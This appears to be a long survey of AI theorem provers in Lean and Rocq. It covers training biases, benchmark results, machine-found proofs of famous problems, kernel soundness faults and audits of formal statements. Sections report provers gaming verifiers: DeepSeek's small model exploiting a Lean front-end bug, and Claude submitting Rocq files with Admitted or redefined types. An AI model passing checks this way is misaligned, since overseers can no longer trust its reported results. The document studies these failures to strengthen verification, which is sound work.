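The supplement to the AlphaProof paper includes a proof with two tactics. One cites the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which shows that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The other, `nlinarith`, does the rest of the algebra. A proof with that algebra written out would use the same argument but receive a larger penalty. The penalty thus mostly favors strong automation, whatever the mathematical idea behind the proof.

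Imitating Mathlib had a more direct effect on method. Even during the main loop, 10% of the training examples came from Mathlib's human proofs. The search settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement imply that after drawing six tactics at a state, the search draws six more only after about 2,150 visits. A given search may therefore never try a proof that starts with a tactic to which the network assigns a low probability. If the search does draw such a tactic, the low probability hardly matters, because the team set τ to 200. At that setting, a tactic with a probability of 0.1% gets an exploration bonus only about 3% smaller than one with a probability of 50%. Imitation can thus keep a valid proof out of one search, but a later search draws its tactics again, and if the unusual proof succeeds, the network trains on it.

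The network learns only from finished proofs, so it learns nothing from a method that never succeeds. Other teams also filtered their problems before training. For ByteDance's prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed every problem that their starting model could not solve under any of their prompts. Ren and colleagues did much the same. This filtering saves computation but limits early training to what the model can already do. The model can still improve by becoming reliable at tasks it could rarely do before.

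DeepSeek's early reward for keeping to the plan is clearly a preference about method. A valid proof received a lower reward if it left out any planned lemma, even if the model had found a better route halfway through. Ren and colleagues found that the rule improved accuracy, especially on theorems that needed several steps. The rule did not affect whether a proof counted as correct in the tests, so it could make unplanned routes less likely by getting the model into the habit of following its plan, but it could not exclude them.

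Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule for one part of their system. A separate model writes outlines, and its reward is

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, F ≥ 0 and J ≥ 0.7; otherwise R = −1

Here N is the number of lemmas, F is a score from Lean, and J is a score from a language model that judges the outline. The judge's criteria include whether the outline follows a proof in ordinary language and whether its lemmas are easier than the theorem. A correct outline with two lemmas always earns −1, so the reward excludes some valid work, but only for the model that writes outlines. The prover that fills in the details gets 1 if Lean accepts its proof and −1 if not, and it can use its tools in any order.

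Resource limits, including the kernel's own timeouts, can exclude a valid proof. AlphaProof's engineers added limits on how long a tactic could run and how large a number Lean could handle. In *h1*, by Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), Lean timed out on all sixteen of the system's attempts at problem 125 from the list of Paul Erdős's open questions. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system that used the same language model, proved it. The theorem was therefore within reach, though this doesn't establish that any of the sixteen attempts was close to a valid proof.

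Gaps in the library usually exclude problems rather than particular proofs, as with the Olympiad geometry that AlphaProof's benchmarks left out. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of advanced algebra, instead supplies the missing definitions. In the benchmark's hardest part, FATE-X, 38 of the 100 problems use concepts missing from Mathlib, which are defined before the problem is stated. A prover can then attempt the problem but has to prove its own lemmas about the new concepts, which makes some proofs much harder to find without ruling them out.

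The strongest bias towards familiar methods may come from the language models themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that every model whose reasoning they could see wrote a full proof in ordinary language before trying to formalize it, without being told to. Such models learned much of their mathematics from human writing, so their plan for a proof probably comes from that writing, before Lean checks anything.

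Training can also leave a prover with habits that are useful neither in Lean nor to mathematicians. *RePro* (2026) describes how the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove, for real numbers, that (x + 5)(x − 4) − x(x − 1) = 2x − 20. The tactic `ring` proves this immediately, but the model repeatedly called `omega`, a tactic for whole numbers, for more than a hundred lines. Jiang and colleagues found that the large version was worse than DeepSeek's general reasoning model R1 at reflecting on its own reasoning in ordinary language, which made its informal proofs less accurate. Lean would have accepted a better proof in each case, so both results concern what a particular model had learned.

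### Provers since late 2025

The scores of AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were soon out of date. The table lists scores on two benchmarks over eighteen months. The number of attempts and amount of computation differ between rows.

| Prover | Date | PutnamBench | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 47 of 658 | 0 of 100 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 86 of 660 | 0 of 100 |
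| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 of 660 | 33 of 100 |
| h1, with OpenAI models | October 2026 | 670 of 672 | 90 of 100 |

Seed-Prover 1.5 is the best evidence among these for training against a checker. Over more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its score on 200 Putnam problems also rose. Its tool calls per attempt fell from 15 to about 10. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a well-chosen set of problems and the accuracy of Lean's verdicts. On the 2025 Putnam competition, which was too recent to have appeared in its training data, the full system solved 11 of 12 problems within nine hours. Two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), and a prover called Aristotle reached gold-medal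 level at the 2025 Olympiad.

The strongest recent results come from h1, a program that uses a general language model instead of a trained prover. Moalla and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, built it to give the model a Lean file to edit, show it Lean's errors and remaining goals after every change, and let it search Mathlib. If a submitted proof fails the final check, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the money runs out. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad at about $8 each. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one run each and the other two after more attempts. It also solved 90 of 100 problems on FATE-X. PhD students and postdocs in algebra had scored 21% on FATE-X in a test by Jiang and colleagues, but they had a far tighter time limit, two and a half hours for five problems,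 and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

h1 prescribes no plan and no division into lemmas, so it also tests whether provers need such guidance. Goedel-Architect, a system that draws up a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents, solved 597 PutnamBench problems in four runs with the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in a single run, at an estimated $1.08 per problem against $1.47. Across 707 problems on which Moalla and colleagues compared their program with more structured systems, they found only two that a structured system solved and theirs did not, and a newer model in h1 later solved one of those. DeepSeek's reward for planned lemmas had helped a weaker model in 2025. It now looks as if a stronger model can do without being told how to organise a proof.

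These scores are weaker evidence about training, because the companies behind the general models do not disclose how they trained them. Moalla and colleagues could not measure how much of the benchmark the models had already seen, although GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 Olympiad. A comparison on 100 research-level problems with known solutions helps to separate the effect of training from that of feedback. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AlphaProof, with no training on variants, solved 43.1% with 1,000 search steps and 48.7% with 16,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.2% on its own, and AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the two, solved 66%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 solved 73 of the 100 without AlphaProof, on a budget of up to $150 per problem. AlphaProof's training had clearly taught a small network a great deal, but a general model could solve more of the problems by responding to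 Lean's feedback while it worked.

Most of this evidence is from Lean, but an experiment in Rocq offers a comparison. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 198 of the 244 test problems in a Rocq version of miniF2F, with only the compiler as a tool. Another 20 of its files compiled but were not valid proofs. Fourteen used `Admitted`, Rocq's counterpart to `sorry`, and six redefined a type, which changed the theorem's meaning. The experimenters then added a stricter final check.

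### What rising scores say about a ceiling

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 Putnam problems and h1 solved 670. Both had to satisfy the same logic, so the kernel's rules cannot have held the earlier prover back. Low scores in one subject are not good evidence of a limit in the checker either. AlphaProof did badly at combinatorics, for example, but its translator had also done badly there, correctly translating 33.3% of the representative Olympiad problems, compared with 81.3% in algebra. The network may have had fewer good problems to learn from.

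People had already solved every problem on PutnamBench and FATE-X, so a prover that knew only human methods could in principle get full marks. A score of 670 out of 672 shows that a prover can reach the level of the Putnam competition, but not whether any of its proofs used an idea that would surprise a mathematician.

To find that out, someone would have to sort machine and human proofs of the same theorems by their main idea, ignoring differences in how they are written. The two Olympiad proofs described above would count as conventional. Bounding the quotient and checking cases is the standard solution to the 1992 problem, and the weighted inequality between means is the standard approach to the 2020 one. But developers chose which examples to print, so these two don't show how often provers do something else. Jiang and colleagues had experts judge whether the models' informal proofs were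 correct, but not whether the methods were new.

Open problems are a better test because there is no known solution to copy, and progress on them has been slower. DeepMind's first, modestly funded runs on the open problems in *Formal Conjectures* solved none. Moalla and colleagues later tried 236 statements that the collection listed as open and settled eight. Even a solution to an open problem need not involve an unfamiliar method. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728, for which nobody had found an earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that Aristotle worked from an informal argument in ordinary mathematical prose by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model.

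## Accepted proofs that no person can read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and which extends smoothly, in only one way, to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its estimate.

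Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the method back to a well-known argument by Stepanov for an easier version of the hypothesis. That argument uses functions that vanish to a high order, which one can detect by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Claude took a new step to make the method work for whole numbers, replacing differentiation with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later set out the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number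 that is divisible by 1,024 and lies strictly between −1,024 and 1,024 must be 0.

Alpöge chose the general approach. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional paper.

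### The checks on the Riemann proof

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any result described as checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement and declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

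Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled his library and obtained the same export, a file that holds the raw proof without the scripts that generated it. Volunteers also wrote a small file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two tools, `comparator` and `con-leche`, confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. Several checkers accepted the export, including Lean's official kernel, `con-leche`, `con-ron`, and programs that outsiders had written in other languages. Both `con-leche` and `con-ron` have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid argument. Because the checkers worked on the export, malicious code in the library could not have interfered with them.

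Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the most detailed checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports his finding that all 175,187 files, containing 17,374,215 lines, compiled. The checker `nanoda` accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and `con-leche` in a little over three. Carneiro's Lean4Lean also passed every file, though Sutherland had to raise its computation limit after five files hit it. The library's five main theorems, which include the hypothesis itself and more general versions, use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the export of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Two further runs of the official kernel were still going on November 22, though that kernel had already accepted each file separately.

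None of these people had read the proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Alpöge himself said the code was "full of garbage" but compiled. An untidy or unnecessary lemma adds to the kernel's checking time, but if its proof is valid, it cannot make the conclusion less certain.

Much of the library turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Two accounts in ordinary mathematical language followed, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and Root.cz reported in early December that nobody independent had yet reviewed the whole argument. Lean accepted the proof before mathematicians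 understood it. They will probably come to understand it, which for Terence Tao and many others is the point of solving such problems.

### Other machine-written proofs of 2026

Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September, rested on Andrew Wiles's proof, which mathematicians had studied for three decades. They had not read the formalization's 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that here too a comparator matched the final theorem to a statement already in Mathlib.

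By contrast, the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is short enough for people to read. Anthropic published it on December 2 as a five-page paper signed by Claude, with 3,640 lines of Lean. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, as a limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument and confirmed it, so Lean provided a second check on every step.

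According to a warning in Anthropic's code repository, no automatic check shows that the formal statement expresses the famous problem and not a weaker one. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples decades earlier in Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but need not have angles, so a valid proof of a formal statement about Banach spaces would only have repeated an old result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the outside auditor Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the proof, ran three kernels on it, and expanded the statement far enough to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. Two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo and one by C. W. Neville, had reached the opposite conclusion. They must contain errors, but neither the Lean check nor Claude's paper shows where.

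People have argued more about the statement of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran their own checkers on the hundreds of thousands of lines and that the proof passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question. The Indian Express also mentions a preprint which argues that the formal proof does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, nobody can learn how the Lean proof works by reading the paper. The formal theorem would still be proved, because the kernel never compares a proof with a paper.

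Lean therefore applied the same test to three proofs and accepted them all: one whose outline mathematicians had known for decades, one that a handful of researchers had read, and one that its own publisher could not fully explain. This is strong evidence that acceptance does not depend on whether anyone understands the method. Alpöge took part in the search, but that does not weaken the evidence, because the parts he could not explain were Claude's and the kernel checked them like the rest.

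### Why the proof is long and the statement short

Formal proofs are usually longer than the arguments they formalize, and the ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. Computational Complexity (2026) says this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science. The Lean code for the invariant subspace problem has about 730 lines for each page of the paper. The code for Fermat's Last Theorem has about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's proof, but that comparison is unfair to Lean because Wiles could cite earlier work that Claude had to build from scratch.

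A theorem's meaning depends only on the definitions its statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, so it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof also needs elliptic curves, modular forms and much else, but nobody has to check that Claude defined those concepts in the usual way. If it had given the name "elliptic curve" to something slightly different and the chain of lemmas still ended in the right statement, the theorem would still be proved, though a reader might find the proof confusing.

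### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is a single proposition:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The opening `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s". Each bracket that begins with an underscore adds a condition on s, and the conclusion comes after the last comma.

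`riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.

The condition `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this condition the proposition would be false, since −2 is a zero with real part −2. Mistakenly writing n for n + 1 would be harmless, because it would only exclude 0 as well, which is not a zero since ζ(0) is −1/2.

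The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it one. The assigned value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Since this isn't zero, the condition doesn't affect whether the proposition is true, but it saves the reader from having to check the value.

The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, means that the real part of s is one half. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean uses real division and gets the intended value. If both sides were natural numbers, Lean would round the quotient down and 1/2 would be 0.

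The definitions that the proposition relies on still need checking. It uses natural, real and complex numbers, their arithmetic, and the function that extracts a real part, all of which people use throughout Mathlib. `riemannZeta` needs more care, because few readers would recognise the zeta function from Mathlib's definition. Mathlib cannot define it everywhere by the series at the start of this section, which converges only when the real part of s is above 1. It starts instead from a theta function (a sum of exponentials), applies an integral transform with some correction terms, divides by a factor that involves the gamma function, and sets the value at 0 separately.

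Readers don't have to check how Mathlib constructs `riemannZeta`, because Mathlib also proves two facts about it. It equals the usual series whenever the real part of s is above 1, and it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine its value everywhere the Riemann hypothesis needs it. A reader can then leave the construction to the kernel and check how Mathlib defines infinite sums, complex powers and derivatives. Some conventions may still be surprising. For example, Mathlib's series can start at n = 0 because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, which makes the extra term vanish.

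The people who wrote these definitions had no stake in Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory to Mathlib, and it appeared in the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* more than a year before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a wrong definition of the functions involved. After Alpöge's proof came out, Sutherland tested whether it also yielded other propositions known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

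### Statements that few people have reviewed

Famous problems like this one have short statements and attract careful readers, so the proofs above can't be used to estimate how often formal statements are wrong. Many research theorems are harder to state. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions in Lean to define a perfectoid space, an object from recent number theory. A theorem about perfectoid spaces can still fit on one line, but a reader who doubts that it is stated correctly has far more to check, and fewer people are qualified to help.

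The risk is greater if a machine writes the definitions too. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, Buzzard said he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions. His example was the moduli space of curves, a space whose points represent geometric curves. Even the statement that it exists is highly nontrivial. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that in 2026 the company AxiomMath used AI agents to turn about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Anyone who states a new theorem using those definitions needs them to be right, and the kernel's acceptance of the code doesn't show that they are.

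Axioms need the same scrutiny. On November 29 AxiomMath announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to further zeta functions. The new code compiles, but it takes three results from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches the theorem it cites. Alpöge's original proof did not need this check because it used only the three standard axioms.

In software, the hardest part may be stating what to prove. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI system that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. "Correct" means the code meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If a compression program's specification required only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that copies every file unchanged would satisfy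 it. One could also require the output to follow the standard file format, so that other programs can open it, but then the specification has to describe the format in full. Even that would not rule out output larger than the input, because compression formats generally allow data to be stored uncompressed. Each requirement makes the specification longer, and most programs have no community of experts who have already vetted it, as number theorists had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

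## The record of faults in the checkers

The argument that Lean does not restrict the method of proof assumed that its kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a statement that doesn't follow from its axioms. That assumption failed several times in the summer of 2026. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on August 10, list five soundness faults that Lean's developers had just repaired, and a possible sixth.

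### Why search makes faults matter more

An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to be one that a kernel overlooks. Suppose the kernel accepts one wrong proof in 100,000. A mathematician who wrote ten wrong proofs a day would encounter the fault about once in 27 years, and would probably notice that the proof made no sense. Each round of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training produced 8,192 attempts. If all of them were wrong, the kernel would accept one about every twelve rounds. That proof would earn the same reward as a valid one, and training would make similar attempts more likely.

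The incentive to exploit a fault in the checker is greatest on problems that the model can't solve otherwise. A false statement has no valid proof, so the model can earn the reward only by exploiting a fault. Filtering the problems may not help. Ren and colleagues kept only those that their starting model could solve, but if the checker has a fault, this filter can let in problems that the model "solved" by exploiting the fault.

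Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, started a discussion of such cases on the Lean community's forum. A participant called GasStationManager expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit whatever fault it came across, since doing so would earn the same reward as a correct proof. The participant advised laboratories to use the safest available check during training, even if it was slower, because the problem is hard to fix after the computation has been done.

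### Where a false acceptance can come from

The worst fault is an inconsistent logic, because every statement then has a formally correct proof, which even a perfect kernel would accept. Jean-Yves Girard found such an inconsistency in the type theory that Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1971. None of the recent cases below involves an inconsistent logic.

More often, the logic is fine but the kernel implements it incorrectly. In the Lean4Lean project, Carneiro treats the logic and its implementation separately by formalizing Lean's type theory and then proving that parts of the checker conform to it. That work exposed one soundness fault, since repaired.

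The third possibility is that the kernel works but the software around it wrongly reports success. A front end, editor or grading script turns the kernel's result into a message, and it may show no error for a proof that the kernel rejected or never received. The Rocq files that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled without proving the theorem are a related case, because the first check tested only whether a file compiled.

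A prover can also exploit a bad axiom, which is not a fault in the checker. Jason Rute recalled that Graph2Tac, an earlier prover he had worked on, found an axiom of `False` that the researchers had not thought to check for.

### DeepSeek's unexpected skill

The invalid proofs in DeepSeek's 2025 results came from the surrounding software. In the first version of the paper, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported the unexpected finding that their small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, which raised the total from 49 to 62. The small model often used a certain technique for the sizes of finite sets, which they presented as a skill it had learned and thought explained its success.

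The day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out on the forum that the paper's two example proofs didn't seem to prove anything substantial. Rute agreed, noting that one of them ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Forum members soon traced the problem to Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous summer. In certain circumstances, its front end never sent the theorem to the kernel and reported no error. Lean's developers had already fixed this in later versions. The forum identified three invalid proofs: the two in the paper and one for a validation problem in miniF2F.

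Thomas Zhu, who did much of the tracing, first thought the model had found the fault by accident. He changed his mind because the small model kept using the technique for no mathematical reason, and he suggested that the skill it had discovered was exploiting a bug. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, had not seen the command that marks the exploit in that system's proofs. These observations are good circumstantial evidence that the model learned the habit in training, but DeepSeek did not publish the training attempts that would settle the question.

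In a July 2025 revision of the paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the small model had used the fault on several Putnam problems, but maintained that the large model's output did not show this behaviour. That claim may be slightly too generous, since the invalid miniF2F proof disappeared from the published solutions and the large model's score in the matching category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17.

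George Tsoukalas, who verifies entries for the PutnamBench leaderboard, rechecked all 49 of the large model's Putnam proofs and found every one valid. The count still fell to 47, because two of the formal statements were much easier than the problems they were meant to express.

Forum members disagreed about how serious the fault was. Patrick Massot objected to calling it a soundness bug, a term he reserved for faults in the kernel, and mainly blamed DeepSeek for not making sure that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Rute replied that hardly any Lean users check their proofs outside Lean's ordinary interface. Both points seem right. The kernel had not accepted anything false, but a verification reward depends on the whole pipeline's output.

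Another false acceptance outside the kernel came to light in September 2026. The security firm Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to show a nonsensical proof as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), and Lean's developers fixed the fault in the next version.

### The kernel faults of 2026

Researchers working with Claude found seven faults in Rocq's kernel in 2026. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critical response to Lean's troubles that July, concedes that Isabelle has had soundness faults too.

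Patrick Hulin found the first of Lean's July faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem, including `False`, but only if the program was running in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain such programs, because users write tactics and other extensions in Lean itself. The developers note that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. They fixed the fault on July 22 in Lean 4.32.1 (2026).

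Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, but the proof was invalid because it relied on a fault in how the kernel handled certain type definitions.

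On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the first fix came one hour later, and the fault was an implementation bug, not a flaw in the logic. The fix reached users the same day in Lean 4.32.2 (2026).

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Only two of the five definite faults in the August list, including the Collatz fault, could affect someone who used the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs. Later versions included further repairs, and Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026) tightened the rules for type definitions again.

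A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts sceptical readers, and the Collatz disproof lasted three days. A false proof of a lemma that everyone expects to be true would probably attract fewer of them, so the quick Collatz repair is a poor guide to how long a less conspicuous error might survive.

### Checking the proof again, elsewhere

The recommended procedure uses `comparator`, which checks the exported proof in a separate process, so Hulin's fault did not affect it. But exporting the proof doesn't help if the proof term itself exploits a fault in the kernel, as in the Collatz case.

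An axiom report can expose a `sorry` or an extra axiom, but the report can be wrong. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem with an obvious gap. Lean did print an error, so a grader that checked both the error output and the axiom report would have caught the gap.

Rute's summary of the DeepSeek case illustrates why graders need several checks:

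| Check | Effect on DeepSeek's invalid proofs |
|---|---|
| Compiling the file | Reported no error |
| Requesting an axiom report | Would have failed, because Lean had not recorded the theorem |
| Rechecking exported proofs | Would have missed them on its own, because there was no theorem to export |
| Comparing the result with a reference statement | Would have found that the theorem was missing |

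The remedy for faults in the kernel itself is to check proofs with another kernel as well. In a June talk, Lean's developers (2026) listed several kernels, including `nanoda`, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Carneiro's Lean4Lean. They argued that disagreements between kernels expose faults that neither would catch alone.

They also host the Lean Kernel Arena, a shared test suite to which anyone can submit a kernel. It contains valid proofs, including the whole of Mathlib, and invalid ones that a kernel should reject. The arena's page *Checker "nanoda"* reports that the program rejects all 97 invalid examples and accepts 148 of the 150 valid ones, with no usable verdict on the other two. The arena allows either verdict on 30 more examples. Some of these concern equalities by definition that a kernel confirms in two steps but misses in one, as in Carneiro's example.

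According to the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "kiota"*, a newer Rust kernel rejects 95 of the invalid examples and returns no verdict on two. It also fails to finish a large file on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Such failures are inconvenient, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. The more serious limit is that any test suite covers only mistakes that somebody has already made or thought of.

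### How much a second kernel adds

If two kernels each accept one wrong proof in 100,000, and their faults are unrelated, about one honest mistake in ten billion should get past both. That rate does not apply to a prover that searches for an invalid proof both kernels accept, because it needs to find only one, however rare such proofs are among random mistakes.

Kumar's disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of `nanoda`. `nanoda` did not share the official kernel's fault, but that version had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. Jeremy Chen had reported the `nanoda` fault, and it was fixed a week before the Lean fault was reported, so an up-to-date copy of `nanoda` would have caught the false proof.

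Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's repair, suggested that both faults surfaced around the same time because models had become good enough to find them. On either account, it would be a mistake to treat discoveries of faults in different kernels as independent. A public report of a fault in one checker can help a search exploit that fault wherever the checker has not been updated.

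Lean4Lean would not have helped, because Carneiro had ported the relevant part from the official kernel, including the fault. Lean's reference manual records a later case in which both the official kernel and `nanoda` accepted a false proof, even though `nanoda` was written separately and in a different programming language. The developers believe that Lean4Lean, although partly copied from the official kernel, does not have this fault.

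A second kernel still makes false acceptance harder, especially if its users keep it current. A third helps more if its design differs from both. The checkers with soundness proofs that people ran on the Riemann hypothesis give stronger assurance, because a formal proof covers faults that nobody has thought to test for. That proof still relies on the logic and on a correct description of the checker.

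### What the faults mean for proof method

In every case here, the software accepted an invalid argument. These faults do not refute the claim that a proof assistant is indifferent to method, as they would if a kernel had rejected valid arguments because they were unfamiliar. The repairs added checks on types and definitions that apply to every author, and none requires a proof to resemble earlier ones.

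The faults do limit confidence in a single verdict, particularly when a model has searched for anything that passes. The checker's indifference to proof method makes this worse, because a kernel does not flag a valid-looking proof for ignoring its own assumptions, which is what made Rute suspicious. A human reader can sometimes notice this in a short proof, but hardly in one of several million lines.

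Anyone with the exported proof can check it again after the checker is repaired. The version of `nanoda` in the arena rejects all 97 invalid examples and accepts Mathlib in about 16 minutes, which suggests that the faults those examples cover had not let false theorems into the library. A trained model is harder to correct. Repairing the checker stops false proofs from passing, but a model that has learned to rely on the fault will keep producing them until further training stops it.

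## Audits of formal statements

DeepSeek's large model lost credit for two of its 49 Putnam problems because the formal statements were much easier than the competition problems, even though Lean had checked the proofs correctly. A second kernel would not have helped, since a kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Someone has to compare that statement with the original problem, and since 2025 several teams have done this for whole benchmarks. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the problem it translates, and these teams look for unfaithful ones, called misformalizations.

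### A search by program

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the widest search, ran automatic checks on 10,318 formal statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench, FormalMATH and CombiBench. FormalMATH is by far the largest, with 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level. CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems.

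Most of the checks look for operations that can behave differently in Lean than on paper. When a checker finds a division a/b, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero. If the statement assumes 0 < b, the proof succeeds. If the proof attempt fails, the checker issues a warning. The checkers treat subtraction, square roots and logarithms similarly.

Three further checks look for defects that a program can confirm. The first tests small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample. The second tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would make the statement vacuous because any conclusion would follow from them. The third looks for axioms that the benchmark adds.

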